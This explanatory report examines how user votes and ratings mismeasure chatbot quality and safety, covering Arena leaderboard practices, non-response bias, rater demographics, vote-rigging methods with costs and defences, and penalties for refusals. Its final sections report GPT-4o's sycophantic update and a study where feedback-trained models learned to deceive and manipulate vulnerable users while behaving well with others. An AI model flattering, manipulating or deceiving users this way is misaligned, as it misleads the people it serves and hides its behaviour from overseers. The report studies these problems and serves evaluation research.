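Developers also have reason to study what Arena's visitors ask, because they can use that knowledge to train a model to do well on those requests. Much of *The Leaderboard Illusion* concerns which developers get the chance to do this. Singh and colleagues examined two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers.

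Singh and colleagues found that some developers' models appeared far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. A developer that serves its own model sees a real user's request each time the model appears. Singh and colleagues estimated that, over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

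LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the true share was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as open, since the paper's similar figure of 8.9% covers only 41 fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models raises it to 38.6%.

Private testing also gives developers more data. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard and 16 on the one for images. When they entered their own models, submitting three versions instead of one raised their share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%.

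The gain from publishing only the best score depends on how much a developer's versions differ in quality. If they are equally good, the gain comes only from luck. On average, it equals the standard error of one score times a factor that grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 1.5 for ten to 2.2 for fifty. With 3,000 votes per version, the standard error is about 6 points, so fifty versions would gain about 14 points, close to LMArena's own estimate of 11. The paper's simulations gave much larger but inconsistent gains, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena rightly pointed out that the size of the gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen themselves.

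Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B in Arena, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 to 30 points, so luck may explain part of the gap, and the rest would reflect a real difference in what Arena's visitors liked. LMArena considers it a benefit of private testing that developers can find their best model, but this is the best model for Arena's requests. A hospital or a bank might have been better off with a version that the developer dropped.

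In the most direct test of tuning, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
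| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the result doesn't measure gains on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing different models, and doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much when humans vote as when GPT-4o judges. Some of the gain would very likely carry over to the live site, but how much is unknown. The experiment included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether this kind of training makes a model easier to jailbreak.

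Old requests are useful for training partly because visitors repeat themselves. In a sample of about 197,000 short conversations from late 2024 and early 2025, removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January. The mix changes over longer periods, with Russian prompts rising from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Some reported changes come from how requests are labelled. LMArena says a stricter labelling model caused most of a large drop in "instruction following" requests.

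A changing mix of requests is a particular problem for models that Arena has retired, because their scores reflect what people used to ask. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. To see how this could affect rankings, they simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with most battles on one kind of task early on and on another later. When they withdrew one model halfway through, all four ranked differently than when none was withdrawn.

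Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the best-known case of a model tuned for voters. It did very well on Arena in April 2025, but the version on the site was not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the one tested.

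Arena has also acted on some of the paper's other complaints. In a later version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models and says that public models usually have an equal chance of appearing. If a developer tested a model privately, Arena marks the model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. Arena has not met two of the paper's main demands. Developers can still test several private versions, with no stated limit beyond what Arena's system can handle, and Arena gives those results only to the developer.

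Arena weights votes to correct for how often each model appears in battles, but it doesn't adjust the mix of requests to match that of any other group of users.

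## Who the raters are and who stays silent

Even if a sample contained the right mix of requests, a satisfaction score would count only the answers people chose to rate. Survey researchers call the resulting error non-response bias, which arises when people who reply to a survey have different opinions from people who don't.

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users are satisfied, and 1% of them click a rating button. The dissatisfied 10% have more reason to click, and 3% of them do. Out of 100,000 users, 900 give a thumbs up and 300 give a thumbs down, so the score is 75%. In general, if a share s of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users rate at rates a and b,

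score = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

In terms of odds, the observed odds are the true odds multiplied by a/b. Here the true odds are 9 to 1 and satisfied users rate a third as often as dissatisfied ones, so the observed odds are 3 to 1. If satisfied users rated three times as often instead, the observed odds would be 27 to 1 and the score would be 96%. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this, since a/b stays the same.

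The score alone can't reveal the direction of the bias. Each row below produces 900 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down from 100,000 users.

| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 3% | 75% |
| 75% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 75% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 75% |

Non-response does less damage in an A/B test. If the ratio between satisfied and dissatisfied users' response rates is the same for both versions, the better version still gets the higher score. But a new version can also change who bothers to rate. Suppose the old version satisfies 90% of users, and dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate it as satisfied ones. Its score is 75%. The new version satisfies 91%, but its failures are more irritating, so dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate it. Its score is only about 72%, even though it satisfies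 more users.

### How often people rate

Few people rate an answer unless someone asks them to. *Reading Between the Lines* reports that users in the Cider Chat study rated something in only about 2% of conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users of Meta's public chatbot rated about 7% of the messages from its larger version. Asking helps, but many users still don't give a rating. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) describes a chatbot competition in which the system asked for a score at the end of each conversation and received one in fewer than half of them.

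Recruited users rate far more of their conversations. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 study participants submitted 96 feedback reports for 111 conversations, a ratio of 86.5%. The share of conversations covered may be higher, because one report could cover several.

Dissatisfied users seem to have been overrepresented among those who rated a Meta chatbot's messages in a later set of conversations. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), users gave a thumbs up to 2.6% of the messages and a thumbs down to 2.2%, so 54% of ratings were positive. Paid crowdworkers judged 82.5% of a sample of unrated messages to be good. If users would have judged the messages the same way, dissatisfied users rated three to four times as often as satisfied ones. But users and crowdworkers don't always agree. When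 crowdworkers checked ratings of BlenderBot 3, they disagreed with 30% of the likes and 21% of the dislikes.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, report a much larger gap. In one deployed system, 34% of the feedback was positive, while their corrected estimate of the true quality was 83%. By the odds formula, dissatisfied users would have had to rate more than nine times as often as satisfied ones to produce that gap. The figures come from an earlier filing by the two researchers, who work at Cisco.

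Their correction sorts conversations by topic, estimates response quality for each topic, and weights the topics by their share of all traffic instead of their share of the feedback. They tested it by simulating biased feedback on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points and the corrected one by 4 to 13. The correction only worked when they supplied rough figures for how often users give a thumbs up and how heavily thumbs down outweigh thumbs up. Without those figures, the estimates were off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and response rates fitted the same counts, as in the table above.

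Other products may have a different bias. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that people may be more likely to rate answers that are very helpful or very problematic. The average rating could then be too high, too low, or roughly right even though the raters are unusual.

Users who never click a rating button may still give feedback in their messages. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found such feedback in 454 of 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 485 of 1,000 from WildChat. All of these conversations had more than one turn, so the method misses anyone who leaves after a bad first answer.

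### Groups that prefer different models

Raters can also differ from other users in age, country or outlook. Outsiders can't easily check this for Arena, because its vote data doesn't identify voters and one person may vote many times, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out. To compare groups, researchers have to recruit people and record who they are.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected ratings of AI models in late 2023 from 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Participants chose what to talk about, and the researchers encouraged them to include personal values and controversial subjects. Each participant rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a sliding scale. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral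 model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the researchers found that rankings from samples of 100 people were unstable.

To test what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone, they also repeatedly drew a small group from the US sample, picked the model the group rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. Groups of men tended to choose models that the whole population liked less. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white group. No model suited most people, since participants picked even the most popular one at most 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

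The largest recent study of this kind comes from Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants and so has an interest in showing that recruitment matters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports judgments from 23,404 people, collected for a leaderboard called HUMAINE. The participants came from 22 groups in the United States and Britain, defined by age, ethnicity and politics. They sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then compared the models on four qualities and overall.

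Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first among older people in both countries.

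Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so chance alone would move them a few places. But because the groups were of similar size, chance should affect the ethnic and political comparisons about as much as the age comparison, so the extra shift between age groups is probably real.

HUMAINE has since grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). In the 15-model subset that the paper analyses, one ethnic group supplied 14,266 votes and another 1,392. An unweighted ranking would give the first group about ten times as much influence as the second.

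### Safety judgments also vary

People disagree about which answers are unsafe, as well as about which they prefer. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. They had 123 American raters each judge every conversation, then removed 19 raters for careless work. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe.

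Even with such a low bar, the majority missed much of what the company's safety experts had found. In 30% of the conversations, most raters chose "safe" while the experts chose "unsafe", and the reverse happened in 4%. These percentages wouldn't apply to everyday traffic, because the researchers chose a sample with many unsafe conversations. Experts aren't always right about harm, but they may notice things that others miss, as clinicians can with medical answers. These experts also wrote the guidelines for raters, so their labels are closer than the raters' to what an attack test measures.

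A majority label also hides how divided the raters were. If 53 of the 104 remaining raters call a conversation safe and 51 call it unsafe, the label is "safe", just as it would be if all 104 agreed. A third of all ratings were "unsafe" and another 6% were "unsure". Some racial groups agreed among themselves more than others, though the order depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest agreement by a standard measure of reliability, while white raters were the most likely to give their group's most popular answer.

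More recent work finds patterns in these disagreements. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) cites research in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and warns that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that demographic groups apply partly different rules. For instance, groups differ on whether a model should refuse or gently redirect the conversation when a user repeats misinformation. The paper doesn't claim that group membership causes these differences.

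### Where attackers appear in the ratings

An attacker can rate a chatbot's answers like any other user. When her attack succeeds, she has little reason to rate the answer badly, since she got what she wanted, so she may give it a thumbs up or not rate it at all.

In the earlier example, attacks make up 0.1% of traffic and succeed 20% of the time. If attackers rate as often as other users, 10,000 ratings include ten from attackers. Suppose they give a thumbs up to the two successes and a thumbs down to the eight refusals. A perfect defence would turn the two thumbs up into thumbs down, lowering the score by 0.02 percentage points. If attackers never rate, the defence has no effect on the score.

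With an indirect prompt injection, the attacker isn't in the conversation, so any rating comes from the user whose email or web page carried the attack.

Meta's chatbot attracted many more attackers than a bank's would. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* classed 60,128 of 227,637 conversations (26%) as adversarial because more than 5% of their messages had been flagged. Yet users marked only 0.1% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, and these marks made up about one in 22 of all thumbs down. The chatbot may have resisted most of the provocation, but some of the people who provoked it were probably pleased when it gave in.

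### Votes meant to change the ranking

Some people may attack the leaderboard instead of the model. An attacker who can recognise an anonymous model by its style can vote for it every time it appears on Arena. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) identified models with more than 95% accuracy and simulated rigged votes on a copy of Arena's records. Moving the fifth-place model up one place took 322 votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. Because the model appeared in only a small share of battles, the attacker would have needed about 206,000 battles to cast those 3,127 votes.

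An attacker can also use battles in which her model doesn't appear. The Bradley–Terry fit estimates all the models' strengths together, so a vote against a rival can help her model overtake it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this with 1.7 million past votes. With 20,000 rigged votes, models rose about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker rigged only her own model's battles. A few hundred votes were enough for smaller gains.

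In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested two further methods on about 100,000 Arena votes: entering copies of a model that loses to the attacker's model but beats that model's rivals, and asking questions in a language that suits the attacker's model. Rigging under 2% of the votes moved many models up two or three places, and combining the methods moved some up by as many as 45. The largest gains needed far more rigged votes, up to 10% of the total for a single method. Rigging that share of Arena's 9.2 million text votes would be very expensive, but a new model may have only a few thousand votes, so each rigged vote would affect its rating much more.

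A few honest votes can also decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched several datasets for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader.

| Dataset | Results removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
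| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert raters) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The two removed votes were losses by the runner-up to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because each loss lowers a model's estimated strength in proportion to the model's predicted chance of winning. A loss to a model 400 points weaker lowers it about 1.8 times as much as a loss to an equal.

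The result is less alarming than it sounds. The search picked the most damaging votes out of tens of thousands, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. Basketball rankings are nearly as fragile. When two competitors are almost tied, a tiny change can swap their ranks, and a buyer would lose little by choosing either. MT-bench's rankings were harder to change, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, though it also compared only six models.

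### What the defences achieve

Arena's developers worked with the researchers behind *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* on defences against rigging. In January 2025, the site already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated visitors. At the time, Arena knew of no attempt to rig its ranking.

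These measures make an attack more expensive without making it impossible. The study writes the total cost as

cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of learning to recognise the model

On a site with no defences, the last term makes up most of the cost, at about $440. If the site limits each account to 100 battles, an attacker who needs 206,000 battles has to obtain 2,060 accounts. If the site also rejects repeated prompts, she has to prepare a new one for each battle, at about $2.20 per prompt, which raises the total to roughly $450,000. A developer promoting its own model could pay much less, because it can recognise its own model's text more easily.

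Arena can also look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. This catches an attacker who votes at random when her model isn't in the battle, but not one who votes according to the public ranking. Arena could catch the second attacker by publishing slightly altered scores and checking whose votes follow them, but that would make the leaderboard less accurate for honest readers.

Min and colleagues also tested a rule that temporarily ignores users who cast the same vote many times in a row, which removed 80% of the gain from the simplest kind of rigging. When they instead discarded votes for any model with less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results, their stronger rigging methods still gained more than six places. This filter would also throw out many honest votes, since a model with a 29% chance of winning should win 29% of the time.

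Some defences may change who votes. Requiring a login makes fake accounts harder to create, but people may behave differently, or stay away, when they can't be anonymous.

### What a representative panel changes

A recruited panel avoids several of these problems. Rating is part of the participants' job, so few stay silent. The organisers also know who the participants are, so they can reweight the results by group. Suppose people over 55 make up 35% of a company's customers but 10% of its raters, and a model wins 40% of the comparisons they judge and 60% of those judged by everyone else. The raw win rate is 58%, but weighting each group by its share of customers lowers it to 53%. Petrova and colleagues similarly weighted HUMAINE's results to match American and British census data.

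Weighting changes how much each person's vote counts, but not what that person asked. In HUMAINE, participants asked for information in 71.5% of conversations and for personal advice in another 10.5%. Health, sports, technology and cooking were among the most common subjects. When participants compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues think it more likely that open-ended conversations seldom reveal differences in safety than that the models were equally safe, and they recommend using specialised scenarios to judge safety.

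With encouragement from Kirk and colleagues, PRISM's participants raised many controversial subjects, such as abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. But a controversial question isn't an attack, and only 0.06% of the dataset was toxic. Even a panel that matched the population perfectly would contain few attackers. If one person in 1,000 is an attacker, HUMAINE's 23,404 participants would include about 23, and the task gives them no reason to attack.

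## When users reward the unsafe answer

Suppose someone asks two anonymous models on Arena for a fake doctor's note to get a week off work. One model writes the note and the other declines. He votes for the model that wrote it, as most people making that request probably would.

If 60% of such voters prefer the answer that breaks the developer's rules, extra votes make the wrong result more certain. With 11 votes, there is still about a 25% chance that a majority favours the refusal. With 101 votes the chance is about 2%, and with 1,001 it is less than one in a billion. More votes measure these voters' preferences more precisely, but a model can still lose points for becoming safer.

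### What a refusal costs in votes

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how much users penalize refusals in 49,938 Arena battles, each with a single request and two answers. He trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled answers and used it to sort every answer in the battles. The classifier was right 88% of the time on answers it hadn't seen. In an ethical refusal, the model cites safety, law or decency. In a technical refusal, the model lacks the information or ability, such as access to today's gold price. A disclaimer mentions one of these concerns, but the model still attempts the task.

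| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Against a normal answer, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time and a technical refusal 13%. The overall win rates are higher because they include comparisons in which the opponent also refused, and when both answers are ethical refusals, any loss for one counts as a win for the other.

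Some models that refuse more often are also weaker in other ways, so Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the length of the answers and how closely they matched the request. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. If a tie counts as half a win, a refusal lowers a model's expected score by about 35 points per battle, roughly 70% of the 50 points an evenly matched model would lose if everyone voted against its answer.

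Refusing an extra 5% of requests would lower an evenly matched model's Arena score by about 12 points. That is more than the margin of error for any model in the top ten in November 2026.

Wording makes some difference. Among ethical refusals, an answer one standard deviation longer won about 9 percentage points more often, and one that stuck more closely to the subject of the request won 1.6 points more often. Longer refusals may contain reasons or alternatives, but Pasch measured only their length, so he can't say whether voters liked either of these. Ethical disclaimers did much better than refusals, winning 27% of their battles against normal answers, but they also provided at least some of what the user asked for.

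Voters were also more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly risky. Pasch ran the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds through OpenAI's moderation tool. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of their battles and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for unflagged ones. He reports that refusals won 15% of the time for requests about illegal activity and 17% for hateful requests, but the hateful group has only 41 cases. Two pairs of categories in his results also have identical percentages, which may be a copying error.

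Voters' approval may not explain the whole difference between flagged and unflagged requests. When a request is plainly risky, the other model is more likely to refuse it too, which alone would bring wins and losses closer together. Either way, refusals of flagged requests lost about four times as often as they won.

Suppose an update makes a model refuse harmful requests that it used to answer, and that these requests make up 1% of its traffic. Suppose also that voters penalise these refusals only half as heavily as the average refusal. The new version would then lose to the old one by a small margin, and about 650,000 votes would give the company good statistical evidence that voters preferred the less safe version.

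### Whether people leave after a refusal

A vote takes a second, and someone who votes against a refusal may still be happy to keep using the model. Kireyev looked at whether people kept chatting. The effect of refusals on this is hard to measure because models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who send such requests are less likely to continue whatever the model does. A simple comparison would therefore overstate how many people leave because of a refusal.

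His method uses the randomness in models' answers. In one pair of conversations from the logs, two users sent Vicuna-13B the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who stayed. With enough pairs like this, chance differences in the model's answers can partly substitute for the random assignment in an A/B test.

Let Y be 1 if the user sends another message after the model's first answer, and 0 otherwise. Write Y(1) for what a user would do after a refusal and Y(0) for what the same user would do after an answer. Kireyev estimates

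effect of refusal = average of Y(1) − Y(0), over the conversations in which the model refused

The logs contain Y(1) for these conversations but never Y(0), so he estimates Y(0) from similar conversations in which the same model answered. He counts two requests as similar if they have similar meanings, measured by a numerical representation of the text, and similar scores from OpenAI's moderation tool. His main estimate combines predictions of how likely the model is to refuse a request and how likely the user is to continue. Given enough data, the estimate is accurate even if one of the two predictions is wrong.

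This analysis assumes that, among requests that look alike on these measures, nothing else affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user stays. A jailbreak phrase that the text representation misses could violate this assumption, since it could change the model's answer and also indicate an unusually determined user. Kireyev calculated that, to overturn the result, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal in 6 of the 13 cases with enough data for a precise estimate. The other cases are less secure.

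Each of the 13 cases is one model on one set of conversations. In 7 of them, a refusal reduced continued use by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect. The table shows only some of the cases.

| Model and conversations | Effect of a refusal on continued use (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | −13.4 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | −9.8 |
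| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 |
| GPT-4o, mostly risky requests | −2.9 |
| Koala-13B | −3.1 (no clear effect) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.2 (no clear effect) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, mostly risky requests | +8.2 (no clear effect) |

The adjustment changed the results substantially for some models. Koala's users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal in the raw data, but only about 3 points less likely after the adjustment. The two GPT-4o results come from the same version of the model, so the penalty for a refusal depends partly on who is using the model.

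GPT-3.5-Turbo's result shows why continued use is only a rough guide to satisfaction. After a refusal, 78% of non-empty follow-ups repeated or escalated the refused request. Of all follow-ups, 41% were empty messages, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. These users stayed to get past the refusal, while someone who gets a complete answer may leave because she has what she came for. The evidence is also limited because both sets of logs come from research sites with many enthusiasts and testers. Still, if a company judged its model by how long people chat, refusals would have counted against the model in about half of these cases.

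### Preferring a wrong answer to no answer

The same preference appears when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people answers to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct, and others were hallucinations (plausible but false). Depending on the group, the system also declined to answer zero, two or four of the questions, citing a lack of knowledge rather than safety.

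People were most satisfied with correct answers, followed by hallucinations and then refusals. Going by the reported differences, the average ratings were roughly 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4 out of five. Participants were not entirely fooled, since they rated the hallucinations about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct answers, but they still liked them much better than refusals.

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest, its average satisfaction is about 3.7. If it instead admits that it doesn't know the rest, the average falls to about 3.6.

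When the system refused only twice, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.2 to 1.9. When it refused four times, giving a reason made no clear difference. Nahar and colleagues also found that occasional refusals didn't make people trust the other answers more, even though refusing might suggest that the system answered only when it was sure. People rated those answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

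*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of refusing requests that could be harmful. Each of the 480 participants asked a chatbot eight prewritten questions and was told to imagine a harmless motive for four and a malicious one for the other four. For example, when asking how companies prevent network intrusions, the participant was either an IT specialist protecting a company or a hacker looking for a way in. The chatbot answered fully, refused outright, refused with a reason, offered a safer topic, or gave a general answer that left out anything a person could act on, which the researchers call partial compliance.

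The table shows average ratings out of seven, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Response | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Ethical appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Refusal with a safer topic | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
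| Outright refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

People playing a malicious role rated the full answer highest for both ethics and satisfaction. When all the terms in the regression are included, they disliked outright refusals somewhat less than people with harmless motives did, perhaps because they expected to be refused. The paper says they reacted more negatively to refusals, but that reading leaves out one of the terms.

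These results don't show that people approve of dangerous help. The questions were deliberately neutral, and Zheng and colleagues had checked that none of the answers contained harmful content. Any textbook covers common network defences in full, so people may have been reasonable to rate a full answer about them as appropriate. The researchers also couldn't verify that people stayed in their roles.

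Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by only 1.4 points compared with a full answer, while an outright refusal lowered it by about 3.5. Partial compliance is therefore attractive to a developer who wants to be safe without annoying people. But the partial answers in the study were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. A nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses might assume such an answer was the best the model could do, whereas an open refusal would have sent her to another source.

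### Conversations that people like and may regret

In the studies so far, users at least knew what they were getting. In other conversations, the answer that pleases someone may also mislead him. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It concerns three ways in which an assistant could harm a user's judgment:

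- It could distort his beliefs, for example by confirming that his family is spying on him.
- It could replace his values with its own, for example by declaring his partner toxic and telling him what he deserves.
- It could take over his decisions, for example by writing every message he sends in a relationship.

The researchers call this disempowerment potential because a single conversation rarely shows whether the harm happened. A Claude model rated each conversation for severity, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

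The most common severe case was potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. That would be 76,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations. The other two kinds were rarer but still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development.

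Most often, the assistant agreed with something the user already suspected, and the user came back with a larger claim. The assistant seldom invented the false belief itself. In some conversations, it answered stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user treated each reply as further proof.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds of harm, that share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

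The ratings looked different when there were signs that the harm had happened. The share of thumbs up was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it, or had come to resent its moral judgments, but it was still above average when they had adopted a false belief. This makes sense because users can only give a thumbs down for harm they have noticed. A person who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks the assistant helped him discover the truth.

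The study screened out users with malicious intent, including those who tried to jailbreak the model, so none of these conversations were attacks. The study also does not show that the distortion caused the higher ratings. People who ask for reassurance may rate more generously in general, each rating was matched with the whole conversation up to that point, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Even so, a developer who searched for problems among the conversations with the most thumbs down would have missed most of these.

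### When ratings become a training target

When users rate unsafe answers higher than safe ones, their ratings mismeasure safety. The ratings do more damage when developers train a model on them, because training makes the model give more of the answers that users rate highly, including unsafe ones.

Developers commonly start with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices to predict which answer they would prefer. It often uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena. If people choose one kind of answer over another a times for every b times they choose the reverse, the fitted difference in reward is ln(a/b). Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with a higher reward while a penalty keeps it from straying too far from its starting point. In the standard version of this method, the best balance between the two is

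new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

where the odds are those of giving one answer instead of the other, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a chatbot complies with 10% of harmful requests. In Pasch's data, refusals of flagged requests lost 43 battles for every 11 they won. With β at 1, training the chatbot with a reward model based on votes in that ratio would multiply its odds of complying by 3.9, so it would comply 30% of the time. With β at 0.5, which lets training change the model more, it would comply 63% of the time.

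Developers don't normally rely on raw votes alone, so this shows how strongly votes can influence a model, not how a finished model would behave. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that gave user votes too much weight. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

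In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI released the changes together, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

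Before OpenAI released the update, offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

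GPT-4o's flattery was easy to spot because it affected so many people, but an earlier experiment showed that training on user feedback can also produce problems that are harder to see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style chats and travel bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who would reward them for it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else.

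It may seem odd that such a small group could have so much influence on training. But a chatbot doesn't have to treat everyone alike, and the average rating is a sum of separate parts:

average rating = 0.98 × rating from other users + 0.02 × rating from vulnerable users

A model that can tell the groups apart can raise its ratings from vulnerable users without lowering its ratings from everyone else. If manipulation raised the thumbs-up rate among vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the total, from 50% to 100%, the overall score would rise by one percentage point. If the model had to use the same tactics on everyone, the other 98% would mark it down and training would remove those tactics. The researchers also tried further safety training and a second model to filter out bad examples. These helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

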